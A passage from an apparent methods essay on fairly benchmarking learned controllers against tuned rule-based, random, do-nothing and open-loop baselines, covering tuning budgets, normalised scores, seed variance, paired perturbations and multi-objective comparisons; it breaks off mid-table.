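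The choice of rule family can matter more than the tuning. In 199 sessions on three simulated walking robots, Wei and colleagues saw agents pass with 43 of 71 SIMBICON controllers but only 8 of 29 based on a clocked rhythm. The agents chose their own designs, so the tasks behind those numbers differ. A tester who had chosen a clocked rhythm as the only rule-based opponent would probably have reported an easy win for the network. It is safer to name in advance two or three families that textbooks recommend for the plant, with a limit on fitted constants, and to report the results for all of them.

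The rule and the network should have the same tuning budget, measured in simulator steps because those are the easiest unit to check. Both counts should include probes, abandoned candidates and earlier projects that supplied the structure. For example, Kunapuli and colleagues found that gradually tightening the reward's position tolerance was key to training their network, so any runs that led to this discovery are part of the network's budget. An 8-gain rule will rarely need 200 million steps, so its tuning should be allowed to stop early once its score has levelled off. Both controllers should also be chosen from the same number of finished candidates. If the network is the best of ten training runs, the rule should be the best of ten tuning runs.

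**The rule should be tuned only on the training conditions, with enough seeds.** If the network trains under randomised physics, the rule should be tuned on the same draws. In sessions run by Wei and colleagues, agents could check their work on five seeds, and the grader used 40 others. Of 115 sessions that failed, 42 had reached the required success rate on the five. This can happen because a controller that passes all five episodes could still, at 95% confidence, fail as much as 45% of the time. After 40 passes out of 40, that limit is 7.2%.

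The comparison should include a rule-based opponent with memory as well as the plain one. Suppose an outside force adds 1 to x at every step on the small plant. The plain rule has a cost of 11. A rule that stores its last reading and last push can calculate the force after one step and cancel it, which lowers the cost to 2. But this memory suits only one kind of fault. If the pushes reverse instead, the rule treats the reversal as an outside force and sends x to 1, 2, 6 and 20, while the plain rule sends it to 1, 2, 4 and 8. The builder should therefore write down which fault the memory is for before anyone runs the test.

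The tester should report the whole tuning curve for both the rule and the network, plotting the best training score so far against the steps used. If the rule's curve is still rising when tuning stops, the baseline is unfinished and the network's win over it is provisional. After all tuning has ended, the tester can also run the hidden test on a few controllers saved during tuning. This would show whether tuning for the nominal condition made the rule more fragile, as it seems to have done for the linear walking rules that Wei and colleagues' agents found by search.

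### Is a tuned rule still a rule?

One objection is that if an optimiser sets a rule's constants by trial and error on a reward, the rule is itself a learned controller, so comparing another learned controller with it can't show whether learning beats rules.

The mathematics supports the objection. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review, treats controller tuning as the same optimisation problem as RL, usually with far fewer parameters. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) places tuning within RL, in a regime where tens of experiments may suffice instead of millions. According to this second review, tuning differs because it deliberately uses structures that control engineers already know to work. The distinction is also becoming less clear. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) have a language model write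 a controller's structure while a separate search fits its numbers, and they report results competitive with deep RL from fewer interactions.

People usually reply by conceding the point and asking about structure instead. If both controllers learn from the same reward under the same conditions, the comparison tests whether a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters does something that a control law with eight cannot. Wei and colleagues built one version of their benchmark around this idea. In that version, the grader tunes the constants, so the score reflects the structure the agent wrote rather than its luck in choosing numbers.

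The reply is right about the ambitious claim. "No simple rule captures this" is a claim about structure, so a badly tuned rule can't test it. If a rule matches the network, it would be strange to defend the network's superiority by pointing out that the rule had good gains.

The objection does apply to a different claim, that RL saves engineering work. The proper opponent for testing that claim is the controller a competent engineer would produce in the time available, even if its gains are set by hand, and the report should give the hours people spent on each side. Many papers seem to use one experiment to support both claims. They compare a network with a quickly assembled rule, which is reasonable evidence about labour, and then conclude that the network generalises in a way that rules do not. A comparison with an untuned baseline can't support that conclusion about generalisation, however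 large the margin.

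## Random, do-nothing and open-loop baselines

Random, do-nothing and open-loop controllers take very little work to build compared with a well-tuned rule, because they don't use feedback, which is information during the run about how the plant has responded. Random actions show whether a controller can pass the test by chance. Doing nothing shows whether the task needs control at all, and an open-loop controller, which follows a fixed rhythm or sequence, shows whether the task needs observation.

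### When doing nothing passes

The benchmark τ-bench tests language models as customer-service agents and scores them mainly on whether a database ends up in the right state. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can also pass. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) puts the retail figure slightly lower, at 5 of 115 tasks. An agent that scores 40% on the airline tasks is therefore only about two percentage points better than one that does nothing.

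A perturbation can also make doing nothing a better strategy. If a change to the point on a line makes x halve by itself at every step, before any push, doing nothing costs 1.33 instead of 11. The rule u = −x also costs 1.33, because it overshoots to −x/2 each time. A network with the same cost would look excellent compared with other controllers' nominal scores, so the do-nothing controller has to run in every condition.

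Testers also have to define what the do-nothing baseline does. If a legged robot's actions are motor torques, an action of zero lets the legs go limp, but if they are target joint angles, zero usually means holding a posture, which may be enough to keep the robot standing.

### Random is not one baseline

In the earlier tables, the random policy for the point on a line applied a push of +1 or −1 at every step and had a cost of 66. Other random policies have very different costs on the same plant.

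| Random policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| +0.1 or −0.1 | 11.6 |
| Any push between −1 and +1, all equally likely | 29.3 |
| +1 or −1 | 66 |
| +1 or −1, each held for five steps | 246 |
| +3 or −3 | 506 |
| +3 or −3, but the motor cannot push harder than 0.5 | 24.8 |

For independent pushes with mean 0 and variance s², the expected cost is 11 + 55s². A network with a cost of 60 beats three of these policies but loses to the other three and to doing nothing, which has a cost of 11. A tester can make the random baseline easier to beat by making its pushes larger.

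How long a random policy holds each action also matters. Atari agents commonly repeat each chosen action for four or five frames, and Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that this time scale is a design choice. A point moving at random in either direction typically ends up twice as far from its start if it holds each action for four frames instead of choosing a new one every frame. The Random agent in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) chooses on every frame, so it is a different baseline from a random agent that holds each action for several frames.

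That benchmark has two other trivial agents. Const repeats one action for a whole episode, and Perturb repeats one action 95% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Their published scores are for whichever action did best in each game, so both scores reflect a small search over actions.

The way a random policy samples actions can also affect its score. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes puzzle games in which an action is one of five keys, an undo, or a click on one of 64 × 64 cells. In a game that allows all of these, a policy that picks uniformly among the 4,102 possible actions clicks 99.9% of the time. A policy that first picks uniformly among the seven types of action (each key, undo and click) clicks one time in seven. If the game depends on the keys, only the second policy has much of a chance.

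A random baseline is also more likely to win at least once if it gets more attempts. On the first level of one of these games, random play has exactly a 1 in 355 chance of winning each attempt, so its chance of at least one win in 1,000 attempts is 94%. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts such odds on introductory levels, but its general limit for random play is one win in 10,000.

Unlike random-action, do-nothing and open-loop baselines, a network with random weights responds consistently to its observations, so some random draws produce a decent feedback law. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller et al. (2020) found that small untrained networks often performed well on classic control tasks, and took this as a sign that a few popular benchmarks are trivial.

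On the small plant, the simplest such network is u = wx, with a single weight w. If w is drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, half of the draws pull the point towards 0 in the nominal condition. The median cost is 11, but the average is about 142 million because the worst draws have extremely high costs. If a tester draws twenty weights and keeps the best, there is a 90% chance that its cost is below 1.05.

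Keeping the best draw is random search, which is a training method. It can produce a strong contestant, but its score no longer shows what happens by chance. (Pan's random-shooting planner also keeps the best of many random draws, so it isn't a random baseline either.)

### A rhythm without sensors

The best-known open-loop baseline for walking robots comes from Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*. Each joint i of the robot follows its own sine wave:

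q_i(t) = a_i · sin(ψ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i

Here q_i is the target angle, a_i the amplitude, b_i an offset and φ_i a shift that sets the joint's timing relative to the others. The phase ψ_i advances at the rate ω_swing while the sine is positive and ω_stance otherwise, and all joints share these two rates. The formula uses no sensor readings, so the whole motion can be computed in advance.

An optimiser called CMA-ES chooses the oscillators' constants by trying many settings and moving its search towards those with the highest returns. The oscillators are therefore learned in the same sense as a tuned rule, but they don't use feedback while running.

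Raffin and colleagues compared the oscillators with four RL methods on five simulated locomotion tasks. Every method trained for one million steps on each of ten seeds. SAC, PPO and DDPG train neural networks, while ARS trains linear policies by a form of random search. The table gives mean returns, and its last column gives the oscillators' returns after three times as much training.

| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Oscillators | Oscillators, 3× budget |
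|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4514 | 796 | 265 | 1241 | 1235 | 2130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10538 | 1770 | 11267 | 2195 | 2400 | 4003 |
| Hopper | 4039 | 1817 | 1240 | 2538 | 1241 | 2056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker | 3192 | 1817 | 563 | 444 | 1508 | 2500 |

The paper concludes that the oscillators are comparable to PPO but don't reach SAC's best performance. That seems right, though PPO's results on Hopper and Walker are identical, including the standard errors, so at least one is probably a copying mistake. The oscillators beat PPO on the other three tasks, and they used about 800 times fewer parameters than PPO and 27,000 times fewer than SAC.

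A do-nothing baseline would have helped show that a score comparable to PPO's is not much of an achievement on this task. The standard Ant reward includes one point per step for staying within healthy limits, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. An ant that stays within those limits without moving therefore earns about 1,000, which is more than PPO or DDPG and not far below the oscillators.

The oscillators also benefited from search ranges that Raffin and colleagues chose separately for each task, whereas the RL methods mostly kept their published settings. Although the oscillators themselves don't use sensor data, they also relied on a low-level controller that turns the target angles into torques by comparing them with the actual joint angles. Raffin and colleagues treat this controller as part of the environment, which is reasonable for robots whose motors accept position commands,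 but the robot as a whole still uses sensor feedback.

The sensor robustness tests altered only the first sensor in the observation list, by adding noise to it, fixing it at 0, or fixing it at 5. Another test pushed the robot in random directions with a force of 5 newtons, about 50 times per episode. SAC's performance fell quickly under noise and sensor failure. PPO and ARS were the most robust RL methods, but their performance also fell. None of the sensor faults affected the oscillators, which lost performance only under the pushes.

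The last test used a real cat-sized quadruped with springs in its joints. SAC and the oscillators trained in a simulation without motor dynamics, randomised physics or special reward terms, then ran ten episodes on the robot.

| Controller | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

SAC lost 95% of its speed going from simulation to the real robot, while the oscillators lost 35%. Raffin and colleagues attribute SAC's failure to rapid, jerky commands, whereas the oscillators are smooth by design. If they are right, the result mostly reflects smoothness and doesn't show that ignoring sensors helps. It also doesn't show that RL fails on real robots, since they deliberately left out the usual methods for making RL transfer. But anyone comparing only the simulated speeds would have picked the wrong controller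 for this robot.

### What later work has added

Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024), in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, learned a separate action for every step instead of using sine waves. On Ant and HalfCheetah, with 100-step episodes and 20 seeds, their fixed sequences performed about as well as SAC, even though the starting state varied. They also recorded SAC's actions in one episode and replayed them without feedback in another.

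That replay is a particularly useful baseline because it keeps the learned controller's actions and removes only the feedback. On the small plant, replaying the rule u = −x from its nominal episode gives the single blind push tested earlier. That push matched the rule in the nominal condition but did far worse when the point started at 3, so how much feedback helps can depend on the condition.

Replaying recorded actions works well when conditions repeat. The ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human play. On the simulated robot-arm tasks in *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), replaying recorded demonstrations succeeds 70% to 90% of the time. In a physical fluid experiment, *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) found that replays performed as well on average as a controller with live observations, as long as the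 conditions were the same. This doesn't prove that feedback was useless, as the paper notes.

Machado and colleagues showed how to expose open-loop controllers. Their test program, the Brute, searches for a good sequence of actions and relies on the Atari simulator responding identically every time. It scored 6,909 on the game Asterix, against 3,501 for the neural network DQN. When they made the simulator repeat the previous action with 25% probability at every step, the Brute's score fell to 308 and DQN's to 3,123. Random starting positions are a weaker remedy because everything after the start is still predictable.

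Learned controllers can also turn out to be open-loop. Nyaupane and Bhupatiraju (2026), in *When Does Feedback Help?*, trained five networks to run simulated experiments on a cell. In each experiment, the network applies two voltage pulses, each short or long, and observes the resulting current. In all 1,200 test runs, every network chose two long pulses, and hiding the current from the networks changed nothing. The networks extracted slightly more information than planners that assumed ideal equipment (0.0407 against 0.0370 nats per sample), but random pulses also beat the planners, at 0.0401.

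The training was short, so this result may not hold for better-trained networks. In a second task, where the best second pulse depends on the first reading, networks with more training used the current. Without it, they exactly matched the best fixed protocol.

Walking robots often depend only partly on feedback. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus, 2026) trained a recurrent network for a $300 quadruped whose motors respond 76 ms late. The network developed its own rhythm and walked on the real robot using only sensors for the body's tilt and rotation, while a small model of the motors supplied substitute joint readings. Once the noise on the joint readings passed about 0.2 radians, the gait held up better with those readings set to zero. The network also kept its rhythm when joint readings arrived an extra 320 ms late, but this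 is weaker evidence of robustness because the network barely needs them.

Feedback still helps at higher speeds. In *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion*, Jia, Roche and How (2026) combined sine waves with learned corrections. At a commanded speed of 4 m/s, adding joint readings to the corrections raised the simulated robot's speed from 2.86 to 3.28 m/s. At 1 m/s, both versions were close to the target. Each figure comes from one trained network and eight starts, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

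### Sensor tests that a blind controller passes

A controller that ignores its sensors passes every sensor-robustness test, even though it can't adapt to anything. Passing such a test therefore doesn't show by itself that a controller generalises.

Raffin and colleagues trained another copy of SAC with noise on the sensor they had been altering, and it coped much better in the test. They attribute this to the network having learned to ignore that sensor, which the task didn't need. This is useful, since a robot shouldn't fall over because of a reading it could do without. But learning to ignore one sensor is much narrower than being robust to sensor noise, and it wouldn't help if the noise moved to a sensor the robot needs.

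A better test combines the sensor fault with something that requires a response. On the small plant, when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the rule u = −x has a cost of 11, while the single blind push still has a cost of 1. If the point also starts at 3, the costs are 19 for the rule and 49 for the blind push. Only the combined test rewards a controller for extracting information from a noisy sensor. For a walking robot, the equivalent is sensor noise plus pushes, with the open-loop controller's score reported alongside.

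### When beating random means something

Beating a random policy is informative in a given condition if the random policy has the same actions, hold times and motor limits as the learned controller, and if the random policy scores higher than both doing nothing and the best available open-loop controller. Otherwise the win is trivial, and the comparison that matters is with the better of doing nothing and the open-loop controller.

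By this rule, beating random on the small plant is trivial in all five conditions tested earlier, because random steps of ±1 always did worse than both doing nothing and the single blind push.

Random is a stronger baseline in tasks that require exploration, where doing nothing achieves nothing and nobody knows a fixed solution. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) ran a random agent about 50 times on each of 43 planning tasks, with a limit of 1,000 steps. Its average success rate was 39.9%, but it solved nine tasks every time and 13 tasks never. No controller can have a higher success rate on those nine, and a single lucky success would beat random on the 13, so the margin over random is mainly informative on the other 21.

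A loss to a random baseline is usually more informative than a win over one. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a random agent solved six levels of the private preview games, and an agent built on a language model solved five. The one-level difference could easily be luck, but the result gives no reason to think that the language model helped.

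## Scoring the comparison

The formula a tester uses to compare scores can determine which controller wins. Suppose three controllers get these invented scores out of 100, where higher is better.

| Controller | Before | After perturbation | Points lost | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 90 | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Heuristic | 70 | 66 | 4 | 94% |
| Random | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

The learned controller has the highest score after the perturbation, and the random policy has the lowest. Ranking by points lost or by share of score retained reverses the order. The random policy loses no points because it had scored almost none before the perturbation.

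In Pan's tape experiment, the controller that tracks a probability for every candidate rule succeeded in 27.3% of episodes under the training rules and 20.2% under new ones, a loss of 7.2 points. The world-model method fell from 6.2% to 3.6%, a loss of 2.6 points. The probability-tracking controller had the highest success rate under the new rules but also the largest loss in points. It kept 74% of its original score, compared with 58% for the world-model method, so which of the two lost less depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the original score.

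Another weakness of share retained is that it depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 100 points to every score in the table, as a bonus for staying upright might, would raise the learned controller's share retained from 80% to 91% without changing its behavior.

### Normalised scores

A normalised score places each controller between a low mark and a high one:

normalised score = (score − floor) / (reference − floor).

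The floor is usually the score of a random or do-nothing controller. The reference is a high score, such as an oracle's or, preferably, the best score achievable from observations alone. The tester computes both separately for each condition because a perturbation can make the task harder for every controller.

Suppose the floor is 10 in both conditions and the reference falls from 95 to 80. The learned controller's normalized score falls from 80/85 = 0.94 to 62/70 = 0.89, while the heuristic's rises from 60/85 = 0.71 to 56/70 = 0.80. The random policy scores 0 both times, so it no longer looks robust. The heuristic loses 4 raw points but comes closer to what is achievable. The learned controller loses 18 raw points, most of which match the 15-point fall in the reference.

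Within one condition, all controllers share the same floor and reference, so normalising can't change their order. Normalising matters when comparing conditions or averaging over perturbation families, where a bad floor or reference can seriously distort the result.

- **A floor that is too low.** Suppose doing nothing scores 60 in both conditions. With that floor, the learned controller falls from 0.86 to 0.60, while the heuristic goes from 0.29 to 0.30. The random floor of 10 had made a large loss of useful performance look like a small dip.
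- **A weak reference.** If the perturbed reference comes from a poor planner that scores 73, the learned controller rises from 0.94 to 0.98, as though the perturbation had helped. On Pan's scale, where the informed planner scores 100, the controller that tracks probabilities scores 108 on the new rules.
- **A small gap between the two.** In a family with a floor of 10 and a reference of 12, a lead of one point becomes a lead of 0.5. One such family can dominate an average over ten.

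Atari researchers usually set a random agent's score to 0 and an average human's to 1. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) note that two algorithms had normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond, which inflated their averages over 55 games. They found a similar problem on Procgen, a set of games for testing generalisation, where papers had normalised scores by PPO's results and a few games largely determined the averages. They recommended using each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead. The safest practice is to print the raw scores, the floor and the reference next to every normalised score.

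### Has the lead grown or shrunk?

The interaction contrast is the lead after the perturbation minus the lead before it:

(72 − 66) − (90 − 70) = 6 − 20 = −14.

The change in the learned controller's lead over the heuristic equals the heuristic's drop in score minus the learned controller's drop, 4 − 18 = −14. The learned controller is still ahead, but the perturbation lowered its score by 14 points more than it lowered the heuristic's.

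The 6-point lead is relevant to the modest claim that the learned controller scores higher while the perturbation is on. Points lost, share retained and the interaction contrast are relevant to the claim that it loses less, and here all three are evidence against that claim. None of these measures can establish the ambitious claim that the network does something no simple rule captures. The lead over the best tuned rule, together with that rule's distance from the reference, comes closest. In this example, the heuristic finishes 14 points below the reference, and the learned controller closes 6 points of that gap.

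A ceiling on the scores can distort the contrast. When both controllers have perfect nominal scores, as in the locomotion study at the start, the contrast can't distinguish a controller that loses less under perturbation from one that was already better without it. In *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), policies trained with SAC and TD3 both earned the maximum reward in every episode on a simulated inverted pendulum, so no statistical test could separate them.

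The contrast is also noisier than the lead, because it combines four averages instead of two. If each average has an independent standard error of 2 points, the standard error is 2.8 points for the lead and 4 for the contrast. The contrast therefore needs twice as many runs per average to match the lead's precision.

### Training seeds and test episodes

Whether a 6-point lead could be luck depends on what counts as one observation. For m training seeds with N test episodes each, the variance of the learned controller's average score is

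σ²_seed/m + σ²_episode/(mN),

where σ_seed is the spread between trained networks and σ_episode is the spread between episodes of one network. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives a version with a third level, for different environments, and warns that pooling all the episodes makes the seed term far too small.

Suppose σ_seed is 8 points, σ_episode is 20, and the tester runs five seeds for 100 episodes each. The standard error is √(64/5 + 400/500) = 3.7 points. With only five seeds, a 95% interval for the 6-point lead runs from about −4 to 16, even if the rule's score is known exactly. Treating the 500 episodes as independent gives a standard error of 0.96 and an interval from 4 to 8, which looks like a clear win.

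Running more episodes per seed barely reduces the standard error, which falls from 3.7 to 3.6 with 10,000 episodes per seed. Spreading the original 500 episodes over ten seeds reduces it to 2.7.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. A t-test showed a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), even though the method was the same. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so some splits are bound to look extreme. Every deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five or fewer seeds per method, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018).

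Repeated runs with the same seed count as a single observation. In *GzDRL* (2026), the learning curves from five training runs with one seed on a simulated hovering task coincided, while those from five runs with different seeds spread widely.

A hand-written rule has no training seed, so only its episodes vary. If a random search tuned the rule, repeated tuning runs serve as seeds. Episodes are the right unit if the claim is about one finished network, such as one a company is considering installing. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes only this narrower claim. It compares policies on 100 shared episodes and doesn't estimate variation between training runs, because it has only eight seeds. *PAVE* (2026), which makes claims about training methods for robots, treats three seeds with 100 trials each as a sample of three.

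The same distinction limits what fast tests can establish. The test by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues needed only 21 episodes per policy to distinguish a PPO policy from a DDPG policy on a simulated four-legged robot. The result compares those two trained policies and doesn't establish which algorithm to train with.

### Pairing the perturbation draws

Some pushes are harder to survive than others, so if the network and the rule face different pushes, part of the difference between their scores is luck. The remedy is to give both the same starting states and perturbations and analyse the difference within each pair of runs. Statisticians call this common random numbers, and *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) traces it to 1953.

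If the two controllers' scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the variance of the average difference over n pairs is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)/n.

With 100 episodes per controller and a standard deviation of 20 points for each, the standard error of the difference without pairing is 2.8 points, so a 6-point lead has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 11.5. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.8, pairing reduces the standard error to 1.3 points and the interval runs from about 3.5 to 8.5. An unpaired comparison would need five times as many episodes to reach the same precision.

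Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured how much pairing runs by seed reduces variance in a simulated economy where a program learns tax policy with or without a basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under one objective, basic income changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. The paired interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, whereas treating the runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

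Pairing increases the variance of the difference when the two controllers' costs are negatively correlated. On the small plant, let θ be +1 or −1 with equal probability and compare the rules u = −x and u = x. Each rule has a cost of 1 under one sign and 1,398,101 under the other, so their costs are perfectly negatively correlated, and pairing doubles the variance compared with independent draws. Such extreme cases are rare, but the correlation is worth checking in a pilot run.

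Two controllers tested with the same seed may still get different pushes. This can happen when a controller draws random numbers from the generator that also produces the pushes. The tester should write out the whole schedule of pushes in advance and replay it for each controller.

Pairing controls for difficulty only on the cases in the test. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates the variation due to seeds, maps, seeds that suit particular maps, and chance within a run. When every contestant runs on the same fixed set of maps, the general difficulty of the maps cancels out of the comparison, but it becomes a source of error again when someone claims that the result holds on new maps. The same applies to a fixed list of perturbations.

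Testers can't pair trials exactly on physical robots, but they can get close. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) matched starting positions by laying a reference picture over the camera image. Two shirt-folding policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time, but both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from another. Testing each policy from a different mix of positions could easily have made the wrong one look better. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend alternating the policies within a session, without telling the evaluator which one is running. After somebody reorganised their lab, one of the policies went from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in 8, from the same starting positions. If they had tested one policy before the change and the other after it, the difference in success rates would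 mostly have reflected the change in the lab.

### Averages that hide failures

A few extreme runs can dominate an ordinary mean, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. To estimate uncertainty, they recommend a bootstrap interval. The tester draws runs at random with replacement within each task, recomputes the score, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. When they pooled runs from 26 Atari games, these intervals were too narrow with three runs per game but reasonably accurate with ten. A test with one task and five seeds has much less data to resample.

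For this kind of test, the resampling should draw training seeds first and then episodes, keeping each pair of episodes together. How the analysis handles seeds can change the conclusion. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study outside the field of control, estimates an effect of 0.0037. The interval was 0.0004 to 0.0075 when the analysis averaged over seeds first, and −0.0031 to 0.0128 when it resampled at both levels. The second interval includes zero, and the paper reports no effect.

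The interquartile mean is a risky headline number for robustness because it discards the best and worst quarters of the runs, and the worst runs are the ones a robustness test is supposed to find. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO 100 times on a pendulum swing-up task, and about 30 runs failed. An interquartile mean would drop 25 of those failures and keep about five among the remaining 50 runs, so a 30% failure rate would count as 10%. If fewer than a quarter of the runs had failed, it would have dropped every failure.

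Reporting the standard deviation doesn't solve this problem. On the same task, the range within one standard deviation of the mean excluded the group of failed runs. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile and plotting the runs at both ends. This requires many runs, because even if 30% of training runs fail, there is a 17% chance that five seeds will include no failures.

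Averaging over perturbation families causes a similar problem. Suppose the learned controller's 72 is the average of 90, 90, 90, 80 and 10 over five families, while the heuristic scores 66 in each. The learned controller has the higher average but does no better than random in the fifth family. If that family is a motor fault on a drone flying over a crowd, the average is the wrong basis for choosing a controller.

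The tester should report the controller's score in its worst perturbation family alongside its average, but the lowest of many noisy scores is partly bad luck. If a controller's true score is 66 in each of ten families and each estimate has a standard error of 4, its lowest estimate will be about 60 on average. The tester should therefore rerun the worst family with fresh draws and report the new score.

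### Many comparisons, and results that stay undecided

If two controllers are equally good in all ten families and the tester runs an independent test at the 5% level in each, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the ten tests uses the 0.5% level. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues applied it when they ranked four robot policies.

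A tester needs the correction to claim that the controller is better in at least one family, because every extra family adds another chance of a false positive. Claiming that it is better in every family doesn't require the correction, since the controller must then pass all ten tests at the 5% level. A tester can also name one main result in advance, such as the weighted total, and report the results for separate families as descriptive.

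False positives also become more likely when an evaluator runs fifty trials, finds no significant difference, then runs twenty more and tests again. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, showed in simulation that repeating a standard test as results arrive pushes the false-positive rate above its stated limit. They designed a sequential test, STEP, that accounts for this repeated testing. When two towel-folding policies succeeded 56% and 92% of the time, STEP needed about 20 of the 50 available trials per policy to tell them apart.

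Other comparisons ended without a decision. One policy for putting a carrot on a plate succeeded in 59 of 100 trials with distracting objects at one frequency and in 68 of 100 at another. STEP and two other sequential tests were all inconclusive. An ordinary 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 22 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a very large one. The lack of a significant effect therefore doesn't show that the policy is robust to distractors.

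To claim that two scores are equal, the tester has to set a margin beforehand, the largest difference that doesn't matter, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. For success rates near 70% and a margin of 5 points, this takes about 650 unpaired trials per controller, even if the observed rates are identical. Few robot studies run that many, and with fewer, such a comparison is undecided.

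Graded scores can settle a comparison in fewer trials. In five simulated robot tasks, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues' test used 598 trials with partial credit for completed steps, whereas STEP used 1,280 scoring only success or failure. However, partial credit measures progress through a task rather than completion. One of the pancake policies that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested flipped the pancake in all 23 trials but finished the task in only four. Whether that policy deserves most of the marks depends on whether flipping the pancake is useful without getting it onto the plate.

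### When there are two objectives

In the autoscaling comparison at the start, the PPO networks broke fewer service limits than the rule on bursty traffic but cost more to run.

Combining cost and violations into a single score requires a weight for each violation, expressed in units of cost. PPO averages 16.3 fewer violations than the rule but costs 24% more, so the two tie when each violation is weighted at about 1.5% of the rule's cost. PPO scores better at any higher weight, and the rule at any lower one. If a paper reports only the combined score, its choice of weight determines which controller ranks first.

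The cost and violation counts don't show which controller is better designed, because they capture each controller at only one tradeoff between the two. The rule targets a processor load of 70. Lowering that target to about 56 would keep roughly a quarter more copies running, at about the same cost as PPO. If the rule's violations then fell from twenty to ten, PPO's apparent advantage would have come from buying more capacity, but if they stayed at twenty, PPO would be using the same money better.

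The tester therefore has to vary the setting that trades one objective for the other and plot cost against violations for each controller. That setting is the load target for the rule and usually the reward's weight on violations for the network, so each point on the network's curve requires training new networks with several seeds. The network should also have to beat the straight lines between the rule's points, since an operator can reach any average on those lines by using one target in some episodes and another in the rest.

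Perturbations move the curves, so the tester has to measure every setting again in each condition. For example, a load target that gives ten violations in normal traffic may give forty in a surge. As with any other tuning, the tester must choose the settings using the training conditions.

Measuring a second objective only in successful episodes can also mislead. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared the smoothness of two policies that put an energy bar on a tray, using only the successful runs (13 of 20 for one policy and 14 of 20 for the other). The policies failed from partly different starting positions, so the averages covered different mixes of easy and hard cases. With paired episodes, the tester can compare smoothness where both controllers succeeded and report the failures separately.

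If one controller's curve is better at every cost, that controller wins the comparison. More often the curves may cross, with the rule-based controller ahead on a tight budget and the learned one ahead when violations are expensive. The paper should then give the cost at which they cross, before and after the perturbation, because the perturbation may shift it enough to change which controller a particular operator should buy.

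## Finding out why the learned controller won

When a learned controller wins a fair test, with hidden perturbations, equal observations, a tuned rule-based baseline and enough seeds, there are still at least four possible explanations. The controller may infer the hidden change and respond to it. It may always act cautiously, for example by making small movements, in a way that happens to work after the change. It may follow a simple rule that nobody thought to include as a baseline. Or it may exploit a cue that exists only in the test.

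All four can happen on the point on a line when θ flips to −1 and reverses every push. The plain rule u = −x then has a cost of 1,398,101, and each of these controllers beats it by a factor of more than 100,000:

- The sign-reversing rule remembers its last reading and infers a reversal when |x| grows.
- A cautious controller always pushes by −0.01x. It achieves almost nothing, so it also does little damage when its pushes reverse.
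- The memoryless threshold rule from earlier pushes by −x if |x| is at most 1 and by +x otherwise.
- A cue reader pushes by −x, unless the test software attaches an extra data field to the reading, which it does only in reversed episodes. Then it pushes by +x.

The table shows how a tester's interference affects each cost. The first four cost columns are for reversed pushes and a start at 1. In the third of these, the controller's actions from a normal episode are replayed without feedback. The last column is for normal pushes and a start at 3, where the best possible cost is 9.

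| Controller | As entered | Memory erased at every step | Normal actions replayed | Extra field removed | Start at 3, normal pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-reversing | 5 | 1,398,101 | 41 | 5 | 9 |
| Cautious | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 90 |
| Threshold | 5 | 5 | 41 | 5 | 12.6 million |
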